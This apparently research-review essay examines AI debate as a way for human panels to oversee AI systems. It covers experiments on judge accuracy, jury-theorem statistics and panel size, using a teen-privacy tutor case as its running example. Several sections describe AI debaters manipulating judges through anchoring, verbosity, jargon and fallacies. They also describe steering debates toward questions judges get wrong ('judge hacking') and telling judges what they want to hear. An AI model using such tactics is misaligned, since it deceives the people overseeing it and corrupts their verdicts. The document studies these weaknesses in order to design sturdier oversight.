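Irving and Askell describe two informal trials in which human experts debated computer science in front of laypeople. In one, even the layperson in the room believed the liar, because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out. In the other, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest side. Two trials prove little, but letting panellists ask questions takes almost no extra effort.

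### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that debate can help people with opposing views. The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, and selected 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

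Each judge gave an opinion, heard from AI advisers for three rounds, and then answered again. Copies of GPT-4o played the advisers in both debate and consultancy, and the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. The advisers could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask them questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before consultancy | After consultancy |
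|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After the sessions, debate was ahead of consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but they reacted differently to a single consultant. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5 percent of the time. Sceptics kept it 60.9 percent of the time, perhaps because they were more used to doubting confident experts.

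After debate, the sceptics were only two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so removing every sceptic would have raised overall accuracy by one point. At least on these questions, a mixed panel would lose very little accuracy by including people with unpopular beliefs.

Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident at the start. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and little confidence in it, 62 percent switched to the right one, compared with 33 percent of those who began wrong and highly confident. Judges were still overconfident after debate, though less so than after consultancy. Many people would come to the tutor debate with strong views about parents and privacy, so panellists may change their minds less than the organisers hope.

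Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges' age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. These AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew their personas and 77.3 percent when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the humans. Although the personas made GPT-4o more accurate, the AI judges did not predict the human judges' decisions very well. They agreed with the humans on about 66 percent of debates, and two judges with these accuracy rates would agree on about 61 percent even if their mistakes were unrelated.

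### The colonel's pockets

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is more worrying. Each of the 369 participants read a single AI debate about one of four mysteries, without seeing the original story, and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most.

In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument. There were four of these:

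- Anchoring kept returning to the facts that the side had chosen to stress at the start.
- Verbosity added detail to make the same overall case look more complete.
- Jargon made ordinary claims sound like a forensic report.
- Fallacies relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Overall, participants shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the manipulations, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but there were too few participants to show that any one style worked by itself. Liu and colleagues had also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI models, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of the effect of rhetoric in general. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win or told them anything about the reader, and debaters with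 those advantages might be more persuasive.

The participants were poor judges. Their overall accuracy works out at about 52 percent, and it was no higher in the four debates without manipulation. They were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and only 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to an advantage for the first speaker. But the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

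In one mystery, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. A colonel is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets, but the real thief is wearing pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. Among participants who explained their verdict, 85 percent of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Many of the rest had noticed the colonel's pockets and decided he had the best opportunity to hide the necklace.

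People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and keen readers of mysteries did worse than people who rarely read them. Knowing about the particular manipulation didn't protect people either. After a manipulated debate, 55 percent of participants said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49 percent after an ordinary one. The 30 percent who could say which side was manipulating them resisted it somewhat, choosing that side 48 percent of the time instead of 63 percent.

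These judges did much worse than the ones in the COVID-19 study because they couldn't ask questions, the debaters had no outside sources to cite, and the false answer was deliberately tempting. A panel on the tutor could be allowed to ask questions and hear from debaters who cite outside sources. But neither experiment used a representative sample. Fewer than 5 percent of the people recruited for the detective-story experiment were 55 or older.

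### When the judge already knows what the AI thinks

People also tend to defer to a system they believe is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the chatbot alone scored 75 percent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

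Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less deferential, and more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. In another experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

The tutor panel should therefore vote before learning which answer the company prefers or what the tutor does now. Otherwise some panellists will assume the company had a good reason for its choice. Keeping this information from them will be hard if schools already use the tutor.

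### Debaters can choose where the judge goes wrong

Judges who are usually right may still be unsafe. In 2025 Irving proposed a way to model this. A long debate comes down to a series of smaller questions that people answer, and he assumes that they are wrong on at most a small fraction of them, written ε (epsilon). Nobody knows in advance which ones. For a question *x* drawn from some distribution μ, the assumption is:

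P(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε

People who judge ordinary questions well may still judge debates badly, because the debaters choose which questions decide the debate. Suppose people are wrong about 2 percent of the questions they meet in ordinary life. If a debate depended on five such questions picked at random, the judges would get at least one wrong about 10 percent of the time. But a debater that would lose if the judges answered correctly benefits from steering the debate towards questions they get wrong, and with enough training it might learn to find them. Mistakes could then decide most debates, even if the judges still got only 2 percent of ordinary questions wrong.

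In the tutor debate, for example, people may overestimate dangers they can easily picture. A debater arguing for disclosure could shift the discussion from how often cannabis does serious harm to one boy who ended up in hospital. The judges might then misjudge the risk, even if they are sensible about nearly everything else.

Irving's partial remedy is to let the debater attacking a claim overrule the human answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. The claim's defender then wins only with an argument that would still succeed if that many answers were wrong, no matter which ones. One objection is that the attacker could use all its overrules on the few questions that matter in a given debate, and so block nearly any claim. Measuring ε is also hard without an answer key. Researchers could give some questions to larger teams with more time and check how often they agree with the original answers,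 but this works only if the larger teams are more reliable.

### What carries over to values

Some of these findings should apply to disputes about values. Padding and jargon can sway judges even when a question has no right answer, and may work better when there are no facts to check. The gains in accuracy are harder to apply to values. Debate moved sceptics towards the scientific evidence on COVID-19, but there is no comparable evidence for how much privacy a 15-year-old deserves.

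Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, also measured how consistent their AI judge was. When different debaters argued the same moral dilemma repeatedly, the judge picked the same answer about 85 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that much of this consistency came from the judge's existing opinions. Some of the dilemmas may also have had an answer that most people would accept, and a good judge should be consistent on those. We can't tell from this experiment whether a human panel would be more or less open-minded.

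Before the debates, the researchers also asked each debater model for its own view several times, in different words, and kept only questions on which the answers were stable. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the side they already favoured. Using the same model for both sides of the tutor debate therefore doesn't make it fair. If that model leans towards confidentiality, the debater assigned to disclosure starts at a disadvantage. Organisers could measure the lean beforehand and run the debate again with a model that leans the other way.

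When debaters could choose their position and were told what the judge was like, for example vindictive, they often abandoned their own view for one the judge would probably like. This is another reason to withhold the panellists' details from the debaters.

In debates where the AIs took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second, the opposite of what the detective stories suggested, so organisers can't assume that either position is neutral. If both debaters write each round at the same time, organisers can show the arguments in one order to half the panel and in the reverse order to the other half.

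### Measuring competence without an answer key

Tests can show whether the panellists understood the debate and whether irrelevant factors decided their verdict on the tutor, but they can't show that the verdict was right.

To test their grasp of both cases, panellists would each write down, after the debate, the best argument on each side and how the other side answered it. Supporters of each view would then mark these summaries without knowing how the writer voted. A panellist who can describe only one case fairly has probably not weighed the other. The test has to be reasonably demanding. In the detective experiment, only two of the 400 people failed a question about what had happened in the story, yet the group did little better than chance.

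**Stability.** A verdict should not change because the speakers swapped places or one of them used longer words. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from UK AISI, includes experiments on how small changes affect human judges, a question on which its authors knew of no earlier work. A panel of 100 is too small to test this. If it were split in half, the two results could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance, and reliably detecting a shift of 8.6 points would take more than 500 people in each group. But the lottery for the panel might leave 1,500 volunteers without a seat, and the organisers could pay them to judge different versions of the debate from home.

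Stable verdicts aren't enough, since someone who ignores the debate and votes by habit will also give them. Some of the volunteers should therefore read a version in which an important fact is different, clearly labelled as hypothetical. For example, it could say that telling parents reliably stops teenagers from using cannabis, to test whether more people would then favour telling them. If hardly anyone's answer changes, the facts in the debate are probably not affecting the verdict. That may be reasonable for someone who thinks confidentiality is an absolute right, but it would be surprising in a whole panel.

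Some of the AIs' claims about the tutor can be checked, such as what the law requires or what a study of teenage cannabis use found. Independent researchers could settle a dozen of these points before the debate, and ask panellists about them before and after it. A panel that ends up with more false beliefs than it started with has been misled, whatever its values. The panellists could also practise by judging a few purely factual debates but, as Irving and Askell point out, nobody knows whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another.

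A panel could pass all of these tests and still reach a verdict that many people find morally wrong. The tests measure the quality of the judging and don't assess how much weight each panellist gives to privacy or parental authority.

### Training, checklists and entrance tests

Training is the easiest remedy to combine with a representative panel, because it changes what the panellists know without changing who is on the panel. It also fits the standard of informed public judgment. Irving and Askell are encouraged by forecasting, where a short course in probability improved people's predictions for a year or more. A single practice round is probably too little, since everyone in the detective experiment had one, with feedback, before the main debate.

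The content of the training could bias the verdict. A course that taught panellists to distrust emotional appeals might lead them to discount the boy's sense of betrayal and rely on statistics about cannabis. Checklists could also bias it. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as some researchers have proposed for courtroom judges. Nobody has yet shown that this helps in AI debates, and a checklist with five questions about evidence and none about fairness would favour arguments based on evidence. People on both sides of the tutor question should try out the training and checklists before panels use them.

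It isn't clear that anyone knows how to identify the weakest judges, though rejecting them with an entrance test is a more tempting option for a developer. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants four tests of reasoning. Numeracy correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.25, and two of the tests had no detectable link with it. On a rough calculation, keeping only the more numerate half of participants would have raised average accuracy by four or five percentage points.

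That is a small gain for excluding half the public. A parent who struggles with percentages may know a lot about what happens when a teenager is afraid to come home. Quotas could restore the right number of people without degrees, but only ones who do well on tests, and their views about school, authority and trust may differ from those of the people excluded.

Some ways of picking good judges make even less sense when the debate is about values. Irving and Askell mention comparing each judge's verdicts with those of other judges, with known expert judgments, or with those of people who had more time. On the tutor question, comparison with other judges would exclude anyone with a minority view, and comparison with experts would favour judges who share the experts' values. Comparison with people who had more time is less objectionable, and a second vote by the same panellists two weeks later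 would make it possible.

A better use of the tests is to give them to everyone and exclude nobody. The organisers would publish the whole panel's vote next to the vote of the members who could explain both cases and had the facts right. If 58 percent of the panel favours confidentiality, and so does 57 percent of that group, weak judging probably didn't decide the result. If the group favours disclosure instead, the other panellists may have misunderstood the debate, or they may have different values from people who do well on tests. The organisers could explain the disputed points again, let the panellists question both debaters, and hold another vote. Panellists who had misunderstood might then change their minds, while those who disagreed because of their values would have no reason to.

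## How many judges does a reliable verdict need?

A panel can be more reliable than any of its members, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. How much a developer gains by adding panellists depends on how well each one judges and how often they are wrong together. If the whole panel reads one persuasive transcript, 100 people may be little more reliable than ten who judged separately.

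### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of judges, *n*, vote on it. Each has the same probability *p* of picking the correct answer, and one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the judges are, so

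P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time, a little more often than any one of them.

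| Judge competence | 1 judge | 5 judges | 11 judges | 25 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45% | 41% | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 63% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 92% | 98% | over 99.9% |

As the panel grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty if competence is above one half and falls toward zero if it is below. The judges in the top row are only slightly less accurate than a coin flip, but the majority of a panel of 101 of them would be wrong five times out of six.

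Judges can vary in competence. If their errors are independent, an average competence a little above one half is enough.

### What representativeness costs in extra judges

The table shows roughly how many more judges a developer needs when it uses ordinary citizens instead of selected experts. Twenty-five judges with a competence of 0.6 are right about as often as five with a competence of 0.7 (85 and 84 percent). As a rule of thumb, if the judges' advantage over a coin toss is halved, a developer needs at least four times as many of them.

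In practice, the number of extra members needed might be much smaller. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, leaving out the sceptics would have raised accuracy after debate by only one point. By the same arithmetic, a mixed panel would need about 12 percent more members than an all-mainstream one to be equally reliable. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, selecting for numeracy would have raised accuracy by four or five points, so a panel that included everyone would need 50 to 75 percent more members to match a selected one.

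The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, which is hard to defend when they all read the same debate. If the assumption held, a panel of 100 would have far more members than the theorem requires at these levels of competence, and a developer could reasonably conclude that keeping the panel representative, with no one turned away, would sacrifice little reliability.

### One transcript, many readers

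Adding judges does not correct flaws in the transcript they all read. In the experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12 percent of debates. Most of those errors happened because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, usually by picking weak quotations, which any additional judges would also have read.

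Judges can also share mistakes they already hold before the debate. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who opens with a falsehood that the human already believes. The other debater's reply will fail if it depends on premises that both AIs accept but the human doesn't. If most of the public holds the same false belief about cannabis, most of a representative panel will hold it too. UK AISI lists moral blind spots, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error in human judges.

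The evidence inside a debate may also be less independent than it looks. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate has no good way to add up correlated evidence. A debater might cite four studies on what teenagers do when their parents find out, all based on one survey. Panellists who count these as four separate findings will be overconfident in the same direction.

The detective stories used by Liu and colleagues show how much this can reduce a panel's accuracy. Participants were right 52 percent of the time overall, and according to the theorem, a majority of 101 independent judges with that accuracy would be right 66 percent of the time. But participants were right 63 percent of the time on one pair of stories and 41 percent on the other. A panel of 101 would almost always have been right on the first pair, but only about 3 percent of the time on the second.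 Averaged over all four stories, it would have done no better than one person. Four stories are too few to establish how common such misleading cases are, but they show why the formula shouldn't be applied to average accuracy.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain why even a large group of judges may be unreliable. Judges who face the same problem have common causes for their opinions, such as shared evidence. Their votes may be independent once the problem and these causes are held fixed, but then nobody can assume that each judge is more likely right than wrong, because some problems are misleading. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the jury theorem, larger groups still do better on average, but their reliability approaches the probability that the problem isn't misleading, which may be well below certainty.

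AI debate makes misleading problems more likely, because training rewards debaters for finding them. Suppose panellists are right 55 percent of the time after a plain debate, and the dishonest side uses rhetorical tricks that lower their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured. A single judge's accuracy falls from 55 to 46 percent, while the accuracy of a 101-member panel falls from 84 to 23 percent. A large panel protects well against one gullible member, but it can greatly magnify a small shift that affects every member.

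In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call exploiting judges' errors "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise their theoretical argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. They also argue that it is crucial to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not just on average.

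How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If each member is wrong about a different 2 percent of ordinary questions, a debater can fool any one of them but will almost never find a question that most of a large panel gets wrong. A panel whose members are all wrong about the same 2 percent is as easy to fool as a single member. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which includes Irving's model of such errors, describes systematic human error as a weakness of debate that both UK AISI and Anthropic have recognised. Nobody has worked out which of the public's errors are shared in this way.

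### The effective number of judges

Statisticians have a convenient way to express how much correlation costs. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same ones. Then *n* judges give a result about as steady as this number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

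The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average vote. For independent judges, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Panel size | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
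| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 83.5 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 2.6 |

If the correlation between judges is 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a conversation between two panellists, 100 judges are worth about nine independent ones. Adding another 400 judges raises that figure by less than one, while halving the correlation among the original 100 raises it by nearly eight.

In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority can still be more likely to be right than its average member when votes are correlated, if the correlation is low enough. He saw this as an argument for free speech, since people who draw on different sources are less likely to share their mistakes. Members of a panel that hears only two AIs, both made by one company, all draw on the same narrow sources, so they may be more likely to make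 the same mistakes.

The best measurements come from juries of AI models, which researchers can test on thousands of questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right on about 94 percent.

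All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

Mixing models from different developers hardly helped. The errors of two models from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two from different developers. Choosing only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. People may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that a panel with a good mix of ages and regions makes independent errors. The traits that quotas balance may have nothing to do with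 why panellists misread an argument.

Other studies of AI juries also found little or no gain from adding judges or votes. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from seven AI judges instead of three. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same model vote several times. Error correlations between votes ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 on a test with deliberately misleading answers, and going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. At a correlation of 0.7, the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from their AI judge on each debate would be worth about 1.4 independent votes, though nobody has measured the correlation in that experiment.

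Human judges seem more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the same questions counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers, depending on the questions. That implies a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16, so a panel of 100 would count as six to eleven independent judges. The people were labelling pairs of sentences, and nobody was trying to persuade them of the wrong answer. A skilled debater might raise the correlation, though a good opponent might lower it.

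If representative judges are less competent, adding more of them can make up for it only if their errors are largely independent. Yang and colleagues predicted their juries' accuracy well by assuming that each question has its own difficulty and that votes are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Under the same assumption, with a correlation of 0.1, five judges with a competence of 0.7 would be right 79 percent of the time. Judges with a competence of 0.6 would never do better than about 73 percent, however many the developer recruited, because most of the public would choose the wrong side in roughly a quarter of the debates. In those debates, a bigger sample would make the wrong verdict more likely.

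### Several debates instead of one

Organisers can reduce the correlation by showing different panellists different debates on the same question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a similar experiment, in which each judge questioned the debaters during the debate and decided when to stop. Judges who asked different questions would have seen different arguments, so a mistake in one debate would not necessarily have affected the others.

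A panel of 100 could split into ten groups of ten, each watching a newly generated debate. If the correlation of 0.1 came entirely from the transcript, each group would count as 5.3 independent judges and the whole panel as 53, compared with nine if everyone had watched the same debate. If half the correlation came from the transcript and half from beliefs panellists already held, the panel would count as about 16, which is still a large improvement and requires generating only nine more debates.

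The debates would need to differ in more than wording. Organisers could change who speaks first and use debaters from several developers, although Kohli notes earlier findings that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The debaters might therefore all make the same mistake about what the law requires of a tutor. Having people write some of the opening cases would help more. However, panellists who have heard different arguments have less in common to discuss.

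### When there is no right answer

These figures all depend on one answer being correct. UK AISI's research agenda similarly assumes that the quality of an AI's output is in theory knowable. For a question like the tutor's, the formula still works if *p* is instead the share of the public that would favour keeping the boy's confidence after learning about the question and thinking it over. The formula then gives the chance that a random panel's majority matches the majority of the informed public.

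If the informed public would split 55 to 45, a random panel of 101 picks the minority's side about 16 percent of the time. This happens because the lottery draws too many people from the smaller camp, without anyone on the panel making a mistake.

| How the informed public would split | Panel of 11 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 45% | 42% | 34% | 19% |
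| 55 to 45 | 37% | 31% | 16% | 1% |
| 58 to 42 | 29% | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 65 to 35 | 15% | 6% | 0.1% | almost never |

The table shows the chance that the panel sides with the minority. The Brexit referendum split 51.9 to 48.1, and on a question that close a jury of 101 would pick the smaller side about 35 percent of the time. With 5,001 jurors the chance falls to 0.4 percent, which is why Sutherland wanted a jury that large for such a question.

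A developer knows how the panel voted and has to estimate what the public would think. If 58 out of 100 panellists favour confidentiality, the usual 95 percent margin of error is nearly ten points either way, so support among the informed public could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 68 percent. With 500 judges, as in the 280 to 220 vote that convicted Socrates, the margin of error is only about four points.

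Quotas reduce sampling error if they cover traits that predict people's views. Suppose 78 percent of one half of the public and 38 percent of the other favour confidentiality, and the organisers set a quota for each half. A panel of 100 is then as precise as a plain random sample of 120. This gain is useful, but it won't make a small panel reliable.

Adding judges doesn't correct a bias in the pool they are drawn from. In an invented example, 57.5 percent of the public favours confidentiality, but only about 51 percent of volunteers do. A panel of 101 drawn from the whole public would pick the minority's side 6 percent of the time. A panel of 101 volunteers would do so 40 percent of the time, and even a panel of 1,001 volunteers would do so 21 percent of the time. Money would be better spent on reaching people who ignored the invitation than on adding seats.

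One debate is also only a sample of the debates the AIs might have had. An unusually moving speech about betrayal, for example, would shift the panel towards confidentiality, just as it would shift the whole public if they watched. Suppose such accidents typically move opinion by five points either way. Nobody has measured this effect for values, but five points is less than the effect of rhetoric in the detective stories. With a 55 to 45 split, the risk that a panel of 101 sides with the minority would then rise from 16 to 24 percent. Adding 400 panellists would cut the risk to 18 percent, but dividing the original 101 among five debates would do the same for far less money.

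### Twelve jurors, six or five

Courts have long argued about jury size, but they have used statistics less than one might expect. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) traces the 12-person jury to 725, when a Welsh king is said to have chosen the number to match the apostles.

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require 12 jurors, a number it called a historical accident. A jury of six had convicted Johnny Williams of robbery, and he had received a life sentence. The Court said a jury should be large enough to deliberate properly, resist outside pressure and have a fair chance of representing a cross-section of the community. It believed that six jurors could do all this, and that the few existing experiments had found no discernible difference between the verdicts of smaller and larger juries.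 Social scientists replied that most of those experiments were little more than the impressions of judges and lawyers.

Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia*, the Court rejected a jury of five. The jury had convicted the manager of an Atlanta cinema of showing an obscene film. This case is closer to AI debates on values, because American juries judge obscenity partly by their community's standards. Justice Blackmun drew on studies prompted by *Williams*, which suggested that smaller juries deliberate less well, reach less consistent verdicts and include fewer members of minorities. He admitted that he saw no clear line between five jurors and six. His evidence mostly compared six jurors with twelve, so it counted at least as strongly against *Williams*, which the Court left in place.

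Michael Saks and Mollie Marti's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (1997) combined 17 studies of six- and twelve-person juries. Larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, more often failed to agree, and may have remembered the testimony better. These advantages apply less to panellists who have the transcript and can decide by majority vote than to a jury that must deliberate to a verdict from memory.

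None of this research supports using a panel of 12 for a disputed value. If the public splits 55 to 45, a majority of five random people sides with the minority 41 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven does so 37 percent of the time. Both rates are close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Criminal juries can work with 12 people because they mainly settle facts, the rules usually require them to be unanimous or nearly so, and the prosecution carries the burden of proof. A majority vote on a disputed value has none of these safeguards.

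### Why the form of the question matters

Brustle and colleagues treat the size of citizens' assemblies as a mathematical problem. They assume organisers draw a panel at random from the whole population, and ask how large it must be for a decision that is good for the panel to be good for everyone.

They first define a representative panel. Suppose each person's view of the tutor is a number from 0 (always tell the parents) to 1 (never tell them). The gap between panel and public is the average distance that opinions would have to move to turn one spread of views into the other. If organisers want this gap to be at most ε on each of ℓ such scales, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need a panel whose size grows in proportion to

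(1/ε²) × (log ℓ + log(1/δ))

The size of the population doesn't appear in this expression, so a country needs no bigger panel than a county. Halving the permitted gap takes four times as many people. The number of scales enters only through its logarithm, so a panel large enough to match the public on privacy doesn't need many more members to also match it on parental authority and a dozen other values.

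The required panel size also depends on what the panel decides. For dividing a budget among *m* projects, it grows roughly in proportion to *m*/ε², and Brustle and colleagues prove that no method of analysis could make it much smaller. Splitting an AI safety budget ten ways may therefore take around ten times as many people as a single decision about how much to spend.

Choosing one point that suits everybody reasonably well is easier than deciding a close vote. Mathematicians compare the problem to deciding where to put a fire station. The chance of a wildly unsuitable choice falls exponentially as the panel grows. For the tutor, the point with the smallest total distance to the panellists' views is the median member's view, with half the panel on either side. In about 95 percent of random panels of 101, that member would stand between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the public. With 25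 people, the range is roughly the 30th to the 70th. So a panel of 101 could be trusted to find a rule near the middle of public opinion, even though it would be unreliable on a close vote between "tell" and "don't tell".

These results don't give organisers an exact number of judges, because the formulas leave out constant factors. They also assume that everyone selected takes part and that the panel chooses what is best, or nearly best, for its own members. Brustle and colleagues leave panels with demographic quotas for future work.

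### Sizes for different uses

For a training signal, a developer should use few judges per debate and many debates. Suppose it can afford 10,000 human votes, and votes on the same debate have a correlation of 0.1. Having 100 people judge each of 100 debates would be worth about 900 independent votes on how well the model generally argues and behaves. Having five people judge each of 2,000 debates would be worth about 7,100. The lottery needs to give the right mix of judges across the whole set of debates, not within each panel of five, which is too small to represent the public. The developer should use the vote share as the signal instead of declaring a winner, because the majority in a panel of five is mostly luck when opinion is divided.

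Judging a factual point within a debate, such as how often parents' involvement reduces cannabis use, takes perhaps 25 people, divided among several separately produced debates. As the table of effective numbers shows, adding many more people helps little unless the correlation is very low. A developer can estimate the correlation by giving panellists some factual questions with known answers. If the estimate is high, better evidence or an independent check would help more than another 75 judges.

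A panel that gives advice doesn't need to be large, because most of the advice's value lies in its reasons, conditions and objections. Thirty to fifty people can produce these, as the Snohomish County assembly did. But their vote shares are poor estimates of public opinion. One proposal there fell just short of 80 percent. If 23 of 29 members backed it, support among similar people who had gone through the same process could have been anywhere from about 62 to 90 percent.

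A general rule on a contested value needs the largest panel, since it will apply to millions of conversations. About 100 people are enough if opinion is lopsided. With 101 voters, chance in who was selected could explain 58 votes for one side, but probably couldn't explain 61. With 501 voters, 273 votes, or 54.5 percent, would be enough. The company should announce the threshold before the debate, so that it can't decide afterwards which narrow verdicts count. If the first panel falls short, a fresh one of several hundred, divided among several debates, could vote on the same question. If the result is still close, the informed public is probably evenly divided, and the company could ask panellists where the rule should fall on the scale between "always tell" and "never tell" and adopt the median answer.

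## Should the judges confer before they vote?

Athenian jurors voted without formal discussion, while members of a citizens' assembly may talk for several weekends before voting. The main argument against conferring is that extra judges help most when they err independently, and discussion can spread mistakes. Discussion can also correct them. A panellist who hasn't noticed that a law quoted in the debate applies in another country will vote on a misunderstanding unless somebody tells her. One who has never known a teenager afraid of his father may not think of that danger until another panellist describes it.

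### How discussion can make a group more extreme

People who discuss a question tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned, an effect called group polarization. If ten panellists mildly favour keeping the boy's confidence, an hour's talk will tend to make them favour it strongly. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) called this regularity striking and largely neglected. He quotes Aristotle's defence of judgment by the many and asks when it holds.

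Psychologists usually explain polarization in two ways. One is that members hear new arguments, mostly for the side the group already favours. In a group that leans towards confidentiality, most of the points people can contribute favour confidentiality, so each member hears several she hadn't thought of and few against it. The other is social comparison. People like to be on good terms with the group, and someone who finds that everyone else shares her view feels safer holding it firmly.

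An AI debate should weaken the effect of new arguments, because panellists have just heard two skilled advocates argue both sides and may have little to add. But it does nothing about social comparison, so if that is the main cause of polarization, a panel could polarize even after a perfectly balanced debate.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed affirmative action, same-sex civil unions and climate change. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, adds that opinions within the groups became more alike and that even people's anonymous statements grew more extreme. A secret ballot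 after the discussion is therefore only a partial safeguard, because it protects panellists who still privately disagree with their group, but the discussion may already have changed their minds.

Mock juries show a different problem. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service sat on over 500 mock juries. The juries' damages awards were systematically higher than the median juror's own figure before deliberation. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award have a built-in advantage over arguments for a lower one.

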